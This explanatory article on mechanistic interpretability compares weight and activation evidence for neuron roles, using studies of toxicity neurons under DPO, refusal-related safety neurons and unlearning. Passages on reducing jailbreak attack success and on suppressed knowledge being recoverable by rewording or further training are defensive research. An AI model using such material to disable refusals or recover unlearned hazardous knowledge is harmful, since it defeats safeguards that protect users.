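# Weights and activations as evidence of what a neural network component does

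## What weights can show and what activations can show

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs are useful. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the weights produce the outputs. Researchers divide a network into components and try to state what each one does. Here, a component is any part whose role is in question, such as a neuron, an attention head, a learned feature or a single connection.

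Evidence about what a component does can come from its weights or its activations. Weight evidence comes from examining the parameters without running the model, such as the direction and strength of a neuron's effect and what the neuron connects to. Activation evidence comes from running the model on inputs and observing the component, sometimes while also intervening in it.

In principle the weights are enough, since together with an input they determine every number the network computes. But nobody can tell from billions of weights which inputs will activate a given neuron, and nobody can run a language model on every possible text. Both kinds of evidence are therefore partial, and they can conflict. A neuron's weights may link it strongly to a concept even though it almost never activates. Tests may also miss the inputs that activate a neuron, so it can seem inactive when it isn't.

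### One neuron

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An output matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which usually have thousands of neurons each, process each token's vector separately.

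Each neuron has incoming weights, its read vector, and outgoing weights, its write vector. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the standard form. With $x$ for the residual stream (after a rescaling step, layer normalisation), $r$ for the read vector and $b$ for a learned offset, the neuron's activation is

$$a(x) = \sigma(r \cdot x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The simplest choice is ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, and a ReLU neuron fires when its activation is above zero. The neuron then adds $a(x)\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its write vector.

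Now take a concept direction $c$, a vector of length 1 in the residual stream that stands for some concept. Researchers find such directions by training a simple classifier on the stream (a probe), by subtracting the average vector on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, or by taking a token's vector from the output matrix. The neuron's contribution to the concept on input $x$ is

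$$a(x)\,(w \cdot c) = a(x)\,\lVert w \rVert \cos(w, c).$$

Many weight-based analyses report only the last factor, the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors' directions agree, from -1 to 1, regardless of their lengths. The length of $w$ also comes from the weights and is easy to report. The activation depends on the input, so it can't be determined from the weights alone.

For example, suppose two neurons have write vectors of length 1. Neuron A's write vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the concept direction, and the neuron's activation is 5 on one token in 100,000 and zero on the rest. Neuron B's write vector has a cosine of 0.03, and the neuron's activation is 0.5 on every token.

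| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the concept | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Contribution when it fires | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| Share of tokens on which it fires | 1 in 100,000 | all |
| Average contribution per token | 0.000015 | 0.015 |

On average B contributes 1,000 times more than A, but on the one token where A fires, A contributes 100 times more than B. A therefore ranks first by cosine and B by average contribution. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. B's contribution is the same on every token, so it cannot help the model tell one input from another, and a constant offset could replace it. A's contribution is rare and large, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to something specific. A test on 10,000 tokens would probably miss it, since there is only about a one in ten chance that the test includes a token on which A fires.

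Many recent models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated neurons, which have two read vectors. A gated neuron's activation is roughly the product of two numbers, one from each read vector. This product can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its write vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both the write vector and the ungated read vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The write vector therefore gives an axis, and the input determines whether the neuron pushes up or down along it. For example, one neuron they examined in OLMo-7B promotes the word "when" through a negative activation, although its write vector alone would suggest that it suppresses the word.

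### How much alignment chance gives

Before a cosine of 0.3 or 0.03 can count as evidence, one has to know what luck would produce. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Searching through many neurons for the best match raises the figure. The largest cosine among $N$ random vectors is roughly

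$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}.$$

Llama-2-7B has 352,256 neurons (32 layers of 11,008) and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. For these values the formula gives about 0.08, which slightly overestimates the largest cosine expected by chance. Neuron A's cosine of 0.3 is far above that. About 19,000 of 352,256 random neurons would have a cosine of at least 0.03 in absolute value, so Neuron B's 0.03 is well within the range expected by chance.

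B adds 0.015 to the concept on every token, even if its alignment with the concept arose by chance. The comparison with chance is evidence about whether the network developed the neuron for this concept, not about how much the neuron affects it.

The figure of 0.08 is also only a lower bound, because it assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, which is not true of trained weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gerstner and Schütze found that 25% of neurons have a write vector whose cosine with at least one of their own read vectors exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, while the typical chance value in that model's 3,072 dimensions is 0.018. Training evidently favours some directions over others, and two vectors that are both close to a favoured direction will be similar for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. If the vectors effectively occupied only 400 of 4,096 dimensions,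 the best match among 352,256 vectors would have a cosine of about 0.25 by chance, and neuron A's match would be much less impressive.

A cosine below the floor is therefore indistinguishable from chance, and one above it should still be compared with a better baseline, such as the same neurons' cosines to unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar baseline when comparing attention heads. It weights each axis by how much the data vary along it, then compares the result with random matrices weighted the same way.

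Even a valid cosine is an imperfect guide to meaning. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with the vectors (1,0) and (0,1), which are perpendicular even though each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1,1). Two perpendicular read vectors can therefore both respond to the same concept, and they found many neurons in which this seems to happen.

### Superposition and the tools of the field

Small cosines are everywhere in a language model because its concepts have to share dimensions. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data. A network with two dimensions for five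 features stored only the two most important ones when every feature was often present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so when one feature is present, its neighbours appear faintly present too. The arrangement is still worthwhile as long as features rarely occur together. A write vector read from the weights will therefore have some overlap with a great many concepts, and only part of that overlap is useful to the network.

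The simplest way to read a write vector is vocabulary projection, which multiplies the vector by the output matrix to show which tokens' logits rise or fall. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 medium with very clean projections. One raises the logits of tokens for years between 1700 and 2050 and has little effect on most others. Other neurons lower the logits of a set of tokens. Activations show, as the projection could not, that these suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and so help to calibrate the prediction.

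Vocabulary projection covers only the direct path from a neuron to the output. In the last layer of the same model, one neuron has the 15th largest weights of all and yet the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron, so by its projection it does next to nothing. When the researchers fixed its activation at high values, the model's ranking of the next tokens barely changed, but its probabilities became much more even. The neuron acts through the final normalisation step. It makes the residual stream longer in a direction the output matrix hardly reads, and the rescaling then shrinks everything else. (Whether the model uses the neuron in this way on ordinary text is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases in which a higher activation made the probabilities less even.)

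Because of superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate them. An SAE is a small two-layer network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each feature has its own direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the feature's activation. A transcoder has the same design but predicts a layer's output from its input, so that its features stand in for what the layer computes. Both methods are inexact. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a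 model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

A virtual weight measures how strongly one component connects to another through the residual stream. If an early neuron writes to the stream along $w_1$ and a later neuron reads from it along $r_2$, the virtual weight between them is $w_1 \cdot r_2$, with any matrices that lie between them multiplied in as well. Every pair of components that shares the stream has a virtual weight, even if the two are unrelated. Virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions are called interference weights.

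The remaining tools intervene in a running model. Ablation sets a component's activation to zero or to its average, which removes the component's contribution, and measures what changes. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another run or another model. Gurnee and colleagues combined a virtual weight with an ablation. For each pair of neuron and attention head, they computed from the weights whether the neuron's firing should make the head attend to the first token of the text. A head that attends there retrieves nothing and is in effect switched off. They then took the highest-scoring layer-4 neuron for one layer-5 head and removed its contribution to that head alone. The head's attention to the first token fell and its output grew, as they had predicted from the weights.

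Interventions give the most direct evidence of cause, but only for the inputs they are tested on. For example, ablating a neuron that is inactive on an input does not change the network's output for that input, even if the neuron affects the output for other inputs.

### Four combinations

Crossing the two kinds of evidence for one component and one concept gives four cases.

| | Fires on the inputs tried | Silent on the inputs tried |
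|---|---|---|
| **Write vector aligned with the concept** | It moves the concept directly, by the amount the formula gives. Later layers may strengthen or cancel this. | It has no effect on these inputs. Another input, or a change to the network, might bring it into play. |
| **Write vector not aligned** | Its direct effect per token is small, though it may add up, or the component may act by another route. | Nothing suggests a role, as far as this concept and these inputs go. |

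A neuron's place in the table depends on the chosen cut-offs and the sample. With a cosine cut-off of 0.1, neuron B counts as not aligned, even though its average contribution is larger than neuron A's. Neuron A moves from the right-hand column to the left if the sample contains the right token. A unit is called dead relative to a given sample if it never fires in that sample. The bottom-right cell is the easiest to read too much into because it combines two absences of evidence. The concept direction might be a poor one, and the inputs might be the wrong ones.

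### Which evidence to prefer

Since about 2023, most work in the field has studied activations, particularly with SAEs. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued against this in a 2025 post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Activations are inputs that have passed through part of the model, so any regularity in the inputs can show up in them, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. The curve will be visible in the activations, and an analyst may well mistake it for something the network has learned.

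In another of the post's examples, the inputs are red or blue squares or circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Training rewards an SAE for keeping few features active at once, so an SAE with four features will learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because each input then activates one feature instead of two. All four features look interpretable, but the model uses none of them as a variable. In a further example, ten neurons together approximate the square of a number. Only one combination of the ten matters to the rest of the network, and it can be identified from the outgoing weights but not from the neurons' activations.

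Evidence from real models suggests that the choice of data affects which features SAEs learn. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on activations from ordinary web-style text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

The main reply, from readers in the discussion of the post, is that weights have no safety-relevant meaning until one knows which inputs they act on. For example, one could know every weight in a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because the same weights could be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are.

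This seems right, even for methods that use no data. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) interprets attention heads in CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space. It splits each head's weights into pairs of read and write directions and describes each direction with a few phrases, such as "mint green". The method needs no images, so it avoids the biases of any particular image collection. But the meaning comes from a list of concepts and CLIP's own text encoder, which supply the phrases. A footnote adds that a write direction's actual contribution also depends on how well the inputs match the read direction and on the head's attention, which make up the activation factor of the contribution formula.

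Other readers objected that one can test a feature by removing it and watching the output. This test would rule out the curve, since removing structure that the model ignores should change nothing. It would not rule out "blue square" in the coloured-shapes example, because removing that composite feature would change the output too. The post's reply was that anyone who has to consult the model's later computations to find the right features has already conceded the point, since its objection was to studying one layer's activations in isolation, not to running the model. The disagreement is partly about purpose. "Blue square" may be enough for someone who wants a readable warning signal, but probably not for someone who wants to predict what the model does on unfamiliar inputs.

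Work in 2026 has tried to make the weight-based alternative practical. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters, four layers) into simple pieces, each with one read vector and one write vector. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination, including combinations that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage.

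They require that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination in order to rule out a lookup table. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate piece for every training input, each tuned to reproduce the model's output on that input alone. These pieces would match the model perfectly on the training data but reveal nothing about how it works. The requirement is only partly met so far. After about 20 steps of adversarial search, the output had drifted moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but after 320 steps the divergence was 40.2. Removing the wrong combination of pieces that count as unimportant on an input can therefore still wreck the output there.

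The method also relies on activations more than its name suggests. Bushnaq and colleagues run the model on each input to determine which pieces matter. Even their "static" measure of how strongly two pieces of an attention layer interact, which otherwise comes from the weights, uses the sign of each piece's average activation on the data. Without these signs, they could not tell whether the interaction usually raises or lowers attention, and the weights of gated neurons leave the same uncertainty.

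In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a weight matrix can be split up in many ways, and that the weights alone do not determine which of the resulting pieces the model uses. Their own method ties every piece to a feature of the activations. They compared it with splitting by weights alone using an intruder test, in which a language model sees four texts on which one piece fires and one on which a different piece fires, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing scores 0.20.

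| Model | Pieces tied to activation features | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, the older method performs at or near chance. The comparison covers only one weight matrix per model, and the people who ran it were testing their own method against a rival's. Both methods also use both weights and activations, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the two kinds of evidence. Still, it suggests that in models with billions of parameters, a decomposition of the weights needs more guidance from activations than the model's final output provides.

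To score the link between two pieces, Cao and colleagues multiply a virtual weight by the first piece's average activity on tokens where the second is active. This is the contribution formula with a read vector in place of the concept direction and an average over a corpus in place of a single token. Because the score uses an average, a connection that matters a great deal on one token in 100,000 will rank near the bottom of the list, and it will score zero if the corpus doesn't contain that token.

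## Toxicity neurons before and after preference training

Safety training is useful for comparing weight evidence with activation evidence because researchers can examine the same neurons before and after it. They can see whether the weights or the activations changed, and measure how much of the new behaviour those changes explain.

### The first account

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that make GPT-2 medium produce toxic text. The model has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They trained a probe to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones, using 561,808 labelled examples. The probe's input was the final layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment's tokens, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They used the probe's weights as a toxicity direction, ranked every neuron by the cosine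 between its write vector and this direction, and kept the top 128.

Some of these write vectors are easy to interpret by vocabulary projection: one neuron in layer 19 promotes swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". To check that such directions affect the model's output, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the layer-19 write vector from the final residual stream while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. An automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. This is good evidence about the direction but weaker evidence about the neuron, because they subtracted the same vector whether or not the neuron fired.

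They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of fitting a language model to human preferences. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected continuation $y_-$. Training minimises

$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_+)}{p_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{p(y_-)}{p_0(y_-)}\right]\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability under the model being trained, $p_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with how the original model treated the two. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 while the toxicity probe steered it towards toxic text. The training data and the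 later measurements therefore share one definition of toxicity.

DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic neurons' read and write vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. On the 1,199 prompts, however, the top toxic neurons had clearly lower average activations than before. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to bypass its ability to produce toxic text, and that DPO had not removed that ability. An analyst who compared only the directions of the weights would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

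These small changes mattered because the residual stream reaching layer 19 had shifted in a consistent direction, out of the region where the toxic neurons fire. Most write vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the stream, although the researchers had expected those in earlier layers to move with it.

This happened because most of the earlier neurons had slightly negative activations on these prompts. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, resembles ReLU but returns small negative numbers (never below about -0.17) for negative inputs. When a neuron's activation is negative, moving its write vector in one direction pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. Each push was tiny, but tens of thousands of them added up.

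Llama-2-7B, the other model tested, did not show this pattern. Its neurons are gated, and both factors of the toxic neurons' activations fell after DPO. The write vectors again barely changed.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

A drop in the toxic neurons' activations doesn't show that the drop caused the reduction in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested whether it did in four models: GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained a toxicity probe for each model, with 91% to 96% accuracy, and ran DPO on the same kind of preference pairs as the earlier study.

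Their main experiment was a form of activation patching. They set selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, taken over the 1,199 toxicity prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt, and left the rest of the model as it was before DPO. If toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, patching them should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did.

One set of toxic neurons contained the 256 whose write vectors had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. The other contained only neurons with at least one word that GPT-4o judged toxic among the ten tokens nearest their write vector.

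| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity score after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of the drop from patching the 256 best-aligned neurons | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Number of neurons with toxic tokens | 59 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Share of the drop from patching them | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

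The first account therefore leaves out most of the effect in all four models, and nearly all of it in Llama and Gemma. The Mistral figure is slightly uncertain, because an appendix gives a post-DPO score of 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would raise the 16.5% to about 18%.

The weight evidence was still somewhat informative. The 256 neurons make up 0.26% of GPT-2 medium's neurons and 0.06% of Llama's, and their share of the effect is about 20 to 300 times their share of the neurons, depending on the model. This comparison is rough, since patching effects need not add up. It suggests that neurons with a high cosine with the probe matter more than most, although they don't account for most of the effect.

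A fixed quota also selects 256 neurons whether or not a model has that many toxic ones. Among as many random vectors as GPT-2 medium has neurons, the 256 closest to any given direction would all have cosines above about 0.09 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure is about 0.05. At most 7 of Llama's 256 neurons have recognisably toxic tokens, so many of the others may have been selected by chance. The toxicity direction is also less specific to toxicity in some models. The tokens closest to Llama's probe include "en", "kommen" and "iyah" alongside swear words.

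An earlier workshop version of the study, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed 31.8% of the reduction to toxic neurons that DPO had deactivated. That estimate came from adding up how far neurons' contributions moved along the probe. The later figures are the better guide to behaviour because they come from changes in the text the model produces.

### When a negative activation reverses a write vector

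To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues computed each neuron's average contribution to the toxicity direction (activation times write vector, projected onto the probe) before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity after DPO and the others contributed more, so much of the change cancelled out, and DPO's effect is the net difference.

The neurons that contributed less after DPO fall into four groups, based on the sign of the cosine between the neuron's write vector and the probe, and the sign of its average activation before DPO. Neurons with a positive cosine are toxic-aligned, and those with a negative cosine are anti-toxic-aligned. The last column gives each group's share of these neurons in GPT-2 medium and in Llama-3.1-8B.

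| Write vector | Activation before DPO | Contribution before DPO | Change in activation that lowers toxicity | Share (GPT-2, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned | Positive | Adds toxicity | Down, towards zero | 6.9%, 25.4% |
| Toxic-aligned | Negative | Reduces toxicity | Down, further below zero | 39.1%, 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic-aligned | Positive | Reduces toxicity | Up, further above zero | 3.2%, 24.6% |
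| Anti-toxic-aligned | Negative | Adds toxicity | Up, towards zero | 50.9%, 25.5% |

Suppose a neuron's write vector has length 1 and a cosine of -0.2 with the toxicity direction. Judging by its weights alone, it appears to suppress toxicity. But if its activation is -0.1, its contribution is (-0.1) × (-0.2) = +0.02, which makes the text slightly more toxic. Raising the activation to -0.05 halves that contribution. In GPT-2 medium, such neurons make up about half of those whose contribution to toxicity fell after preference training, and a search for toxic write vectors would miss them all.

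Weights alone can also mislead. Yang and colleagues report in an appendix that most of the 100 best-aligned toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium had weakly negative average activations both before and after DPO. On average, then, these neurons pushed very slightly against toxicity. They may still have fired strongly on a few tokens, which an average would hide.

In GPT-2 medium, 87% of neurons have negative activations, as do about 50% in the other three models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to activation functions that let small negative values through. That explains GPT-2, but a gated neuron's activation is a product that can take either sign anyway, so one would expect roughly half of such activations to be negative. A slightly negative gate value also reverses the product's sign, and Gerstner and Schütze found clear cases in which this matters.

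*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a gated neuron whose write vector promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and closing brackets. The neuron promotes these tokens on code with comparison and minus signs, where its activation reaches +2.76. It suppresses them on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", where its activation is -4.53.

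The sign matters for whole models as well. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports an experiment on the 2% of neurons whose activations are distributed least like a bell curve. Flipping the sign of these neurons' negative activations, without changing their size, raised the model's perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Setting the negative activations to zero did less damage. It is therefore risky to treat a neuron with a small negative activation as switched off.

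### Patching all four groups

Yang and colleagues next patched the four groups into the original model one after another. The table shows how much of DPO's toxicity reduction the patches had reproduced after each addition, calculated from Yang and colleagues' toxicity scores.

| Groups patched so far | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
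| + anti-toxic-aligned, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| + toxic-aligned, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| + anti-toxic-aligned, positive | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Together, the four groups reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral. Perplexity barely changed, but a second measure of language quality, the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones, fell by about 5% to 12%.

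Only the toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations fit the first account, and even in GPT-2 they yield less than half of the effect. In three of the four models, the largest gain came from adding neurons whose write vectors point away from toxicity and whose activations are negative. But these gains depend on the order of patching, and the shares can't simply be added together. In Mistral, patching about 70,000 toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations reproduced 2% of the effect, while patching the 256 best-aligned neurons reproduced 16.5%.

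Some of this result follows from how Yang and colleagues chose the groups. They kept only neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen, about half of the network. They acknowledge that leaving out the neurons whose contribution had risen is probably why patching can outperform DPO. Their finding that activations fell in toxic-aligned neurons and rose in anti-toxic-aligned ones also follows from this selection. Since the write vectors hardly changed, a neuron's contribution could fall only if its activation moved in that direction.

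The selection of neurons did not guarantee the patching results, because toxicity could have stayed the same if the probe direction had little to do with what the model writes. As a check, the researchers patched the neurons whose contributions had risen, and toxicity increased in every model (from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2 medium). So a neuron's measured contribution to the probe direction predicts the toxicity of the output, at least when summed over many neurons.

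The four groups are probably not specialised in any way. There was essentially no correlation between a neuron's cosine with the probe and the change in its activation under DPO (at most 0.004 in any model). There was also no minimum cosine for joining a group, so half of a set of random vectors would count as toxic-aligned.

Another of their checks supports this. They extracted three toxicity directions from GPT-2's 128 best-aligned write vectors, corresponding roughly to swearing, mild insults and sexual terms. Of all the model's write vectors, 74.7% were aligned with at least one of these directions and against at least one other. If every sign were a coin toss, the expected figure would be 75%. So for most neurons, being "toxic-aligned" is probably no evidence of what the neuron is for. The neuron still has a small, real effect on toxicity, which DPO can use.

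This account overlaps with the first. Lee and colleagues had already found that DPO makes tiny changes to many neurons, but they interpreted these changes as a way of bypassing a few toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the many small changes themselves produce most of the reduction in toxicity. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a rival method for unlearning toxicity, also reports that DPO's changes are small and spread over many tokens and layers.

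Yang and colleagues also tried to imitate DPO without any information from the DPO-trained model. They grouped neurons by write direction and activation sign, took the 55% in each group best aligned with the probe, and changed each selected neuron's activation by 1% in whichever direction lowers toxicity. This matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and beat it in the other three models, though overlap with real text again fell somewhat. Replacing the probe with the difference between the vectors of five toxic words and five friendly words worked less well but still cut toxicity substantially.

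This is good evidence that a neuron's write direction and the sign of its activation together predict which way it pushes. It is weaker evidence about how DPO works, because pushing half the network along the toxicity direction would probably reduce toxicity whatever DPO does.

### What the shares do not measure

The percentages in this study are shares of a training effect, so they don't show how often a toxic neuron fires. A neuron has a share of zero if it fires constantly but equally before and after DPO, or if it never fires on the 1,199 prompts. The 256 neurons that account for 3.1% of the effect in Llama could therefore be very active, almost silent or anything in between.

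The patches also use a single number for each neuron, averaged over about 24,000 tokens. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token in 1,000 and zero elsewhere, and DPO reduces it to zero on every token. Its average activation falls from 0.005 to zero. Setting the neuron to its new average on every token would remove the activation of 5, as DPO did. Shifting every activation by the change in the average would only lower the 5 to 4.995.

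The paper describes the procedure as setting activations to match the averages. But fixing more than half of a model's neurons at constant values would normally ruin its predictions, and perplexity barely changed. This suggests that the procedure may have been closer to shifting the activations than fixing them. In that case, the study would understate the importance of neurons that matter only on rare tokens, which plausibly include toxic neurons.

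The patches cover only MLP neurons, so the study doesn't measure the effect of changes in the attention heads. All the prompts came from a set chosen to provoke toxicity, so the results may not carry over to ordinary text.

### Scoring safety neurons in 2026

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) look for neurons that help a model refuse harmful requests, scoring each neuron by both its write vector and its activation. They use 51 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differ in as little as one word, such as "bomb" and "model". For each layer, the refusal direction is the difference between the average residual streams during the model's responses to the two sets of prompts. A neuron's score is its average contribution to that direction while the model responds to harmful prompts. This handles the sign problem, since a neuron with a negative activation and a write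 vector pointing away from refusal correctly gets a positive score.

In six models, removing the highest-scoring neurons sharply reduced the refusal signal written by later attention heads, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Multiplying the write vectors of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5 raised the share of safe responses under one automated attack from 27% to 88% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 6% to 22% in Guanaco-7B.

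Random neurons are a fairly easy comparison because most of them write very little in any direction. Neurons with equally large outputs in unrelated directions would be a harder comparison. The score also uses only the responses to harmful prompts, so a neuron that writes a little along the refusal direction on every text can score well without responding to harm in particular.

Chu and colleagues also checked whether the selection depends on the prompts by repeating it on five random subsets, each with 80% of the pairs. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.72 in Guanaco-7B to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. This is reassuring, but any two subsets share most of their prompts, so a completely new set might give less overlap.

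Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, address the problem of false selections. They record activations at the last token of 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, and test whether each neuron's average activation differs between the two sets. They count the two read vectors of a gated neuron separately, which gives 1,060,864 candidates in Qwen2.5-7B. At an ordinary 5% significance threshold, about 53,000 candidates would pass by chance even if none responded to harm.

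They therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05\,k/m$, where $k$ is its position in the list, and accepts the neurons up to that point. Under standard assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted neurons are false selections on average. The researchers then drop neurons that are also strongly active on ordinary exam questions, rank the rest by how well each separates harmful from benign prompts, and keep a fixed number.

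Under the 5% guarantee, a selection is false only if the neuron's average activation does not really differ between the two sets of prompts. The sets come from different collections and presumably differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so a neuron could pass the test because it responds to topic or style. Zhao and colleagues note that almost every neuron differs statistically between the sets, so the ranking and the fixed number mostly determine which neurons are selected.

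They also keep only neurons with higher activations on harmful prompts. This criterion is partly arbitrary because flipping the signs of both the ungated read vector and the write vector doesn't change the model's output.

The selection still worked better in practice than an older method that picks neurons by their weights in a trained classifier. Zhao and colleagues held the selected neurons at their average activations for harmful prompts, which makes the model more likely to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, fixing 1,000 neurons this way cut the success rate of attacks from 33.1% to 1.1% and lowered a general helpfulness score from 6.60 to 5.22. The older method selected 10,811 neurons, and fixing those cut the success rate to 0.1% and lowered helpfulness to 4.08. Some of the extra harm to helpfulness may come from fixing ten times as many neurons.

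Tripwire never examines write vectors, so a neuron that responds reliably to harmful prompts could pass all of its filters even if its write vector is unrelated to refusal. Chu and colleagues' score for that neuron would be near zero.

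## Concepts that stay in the weights after unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose a particular piece of knowledge, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or hazardous biology. Ideally, the resulting model would match one trained from scratch without the relevant texts. Retraining is usually too expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead.

Evaluators mostly test unlearning by asking the model questions about the removed topic. Wrong answers can't show that the knowledge is gone, because the questions are only a sample and a model can hold information internally that never reaches its output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to argue that if the last stage of the model doesn't use a concept, the output carries almost no information about it, even if the hidden states still carry a lot.

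Researchers call this suppression, as opposed to erasure. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a level between the two, at which the internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. Rewording a question or training the model a little further can bring suppressed knowledge back.

### How ConceptVectors finds its neurons

Preference training reduced toxicity while leaving the toxic neurons' write vectors almost unchanged. Hong, Yu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in unlearning. Their 2024 paper, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, has a 2025 conference version titled *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, covers OLMo-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B, each with 352,256 candidate write vectors.

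The researchers first computed each write vector's average effect on the logits of the whole vocabulary and used it to discard 30% of the vectors in every layer. For each of the remaining 247,000 or so, GPT-4 read the 200 tokens that the vector promotes most and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly they concentrate on one specialised topic. The researchers then reviewed by hand the vectors that scored above 0.85 and kept those with a clear, concrete concept, taking none from the early layers, where concepts tend to be broad or grammatical. This left 130 vectors in Llama and 245 in OLMo, about one in 2,700 and one in 1,400 of all the write vectors in each model.

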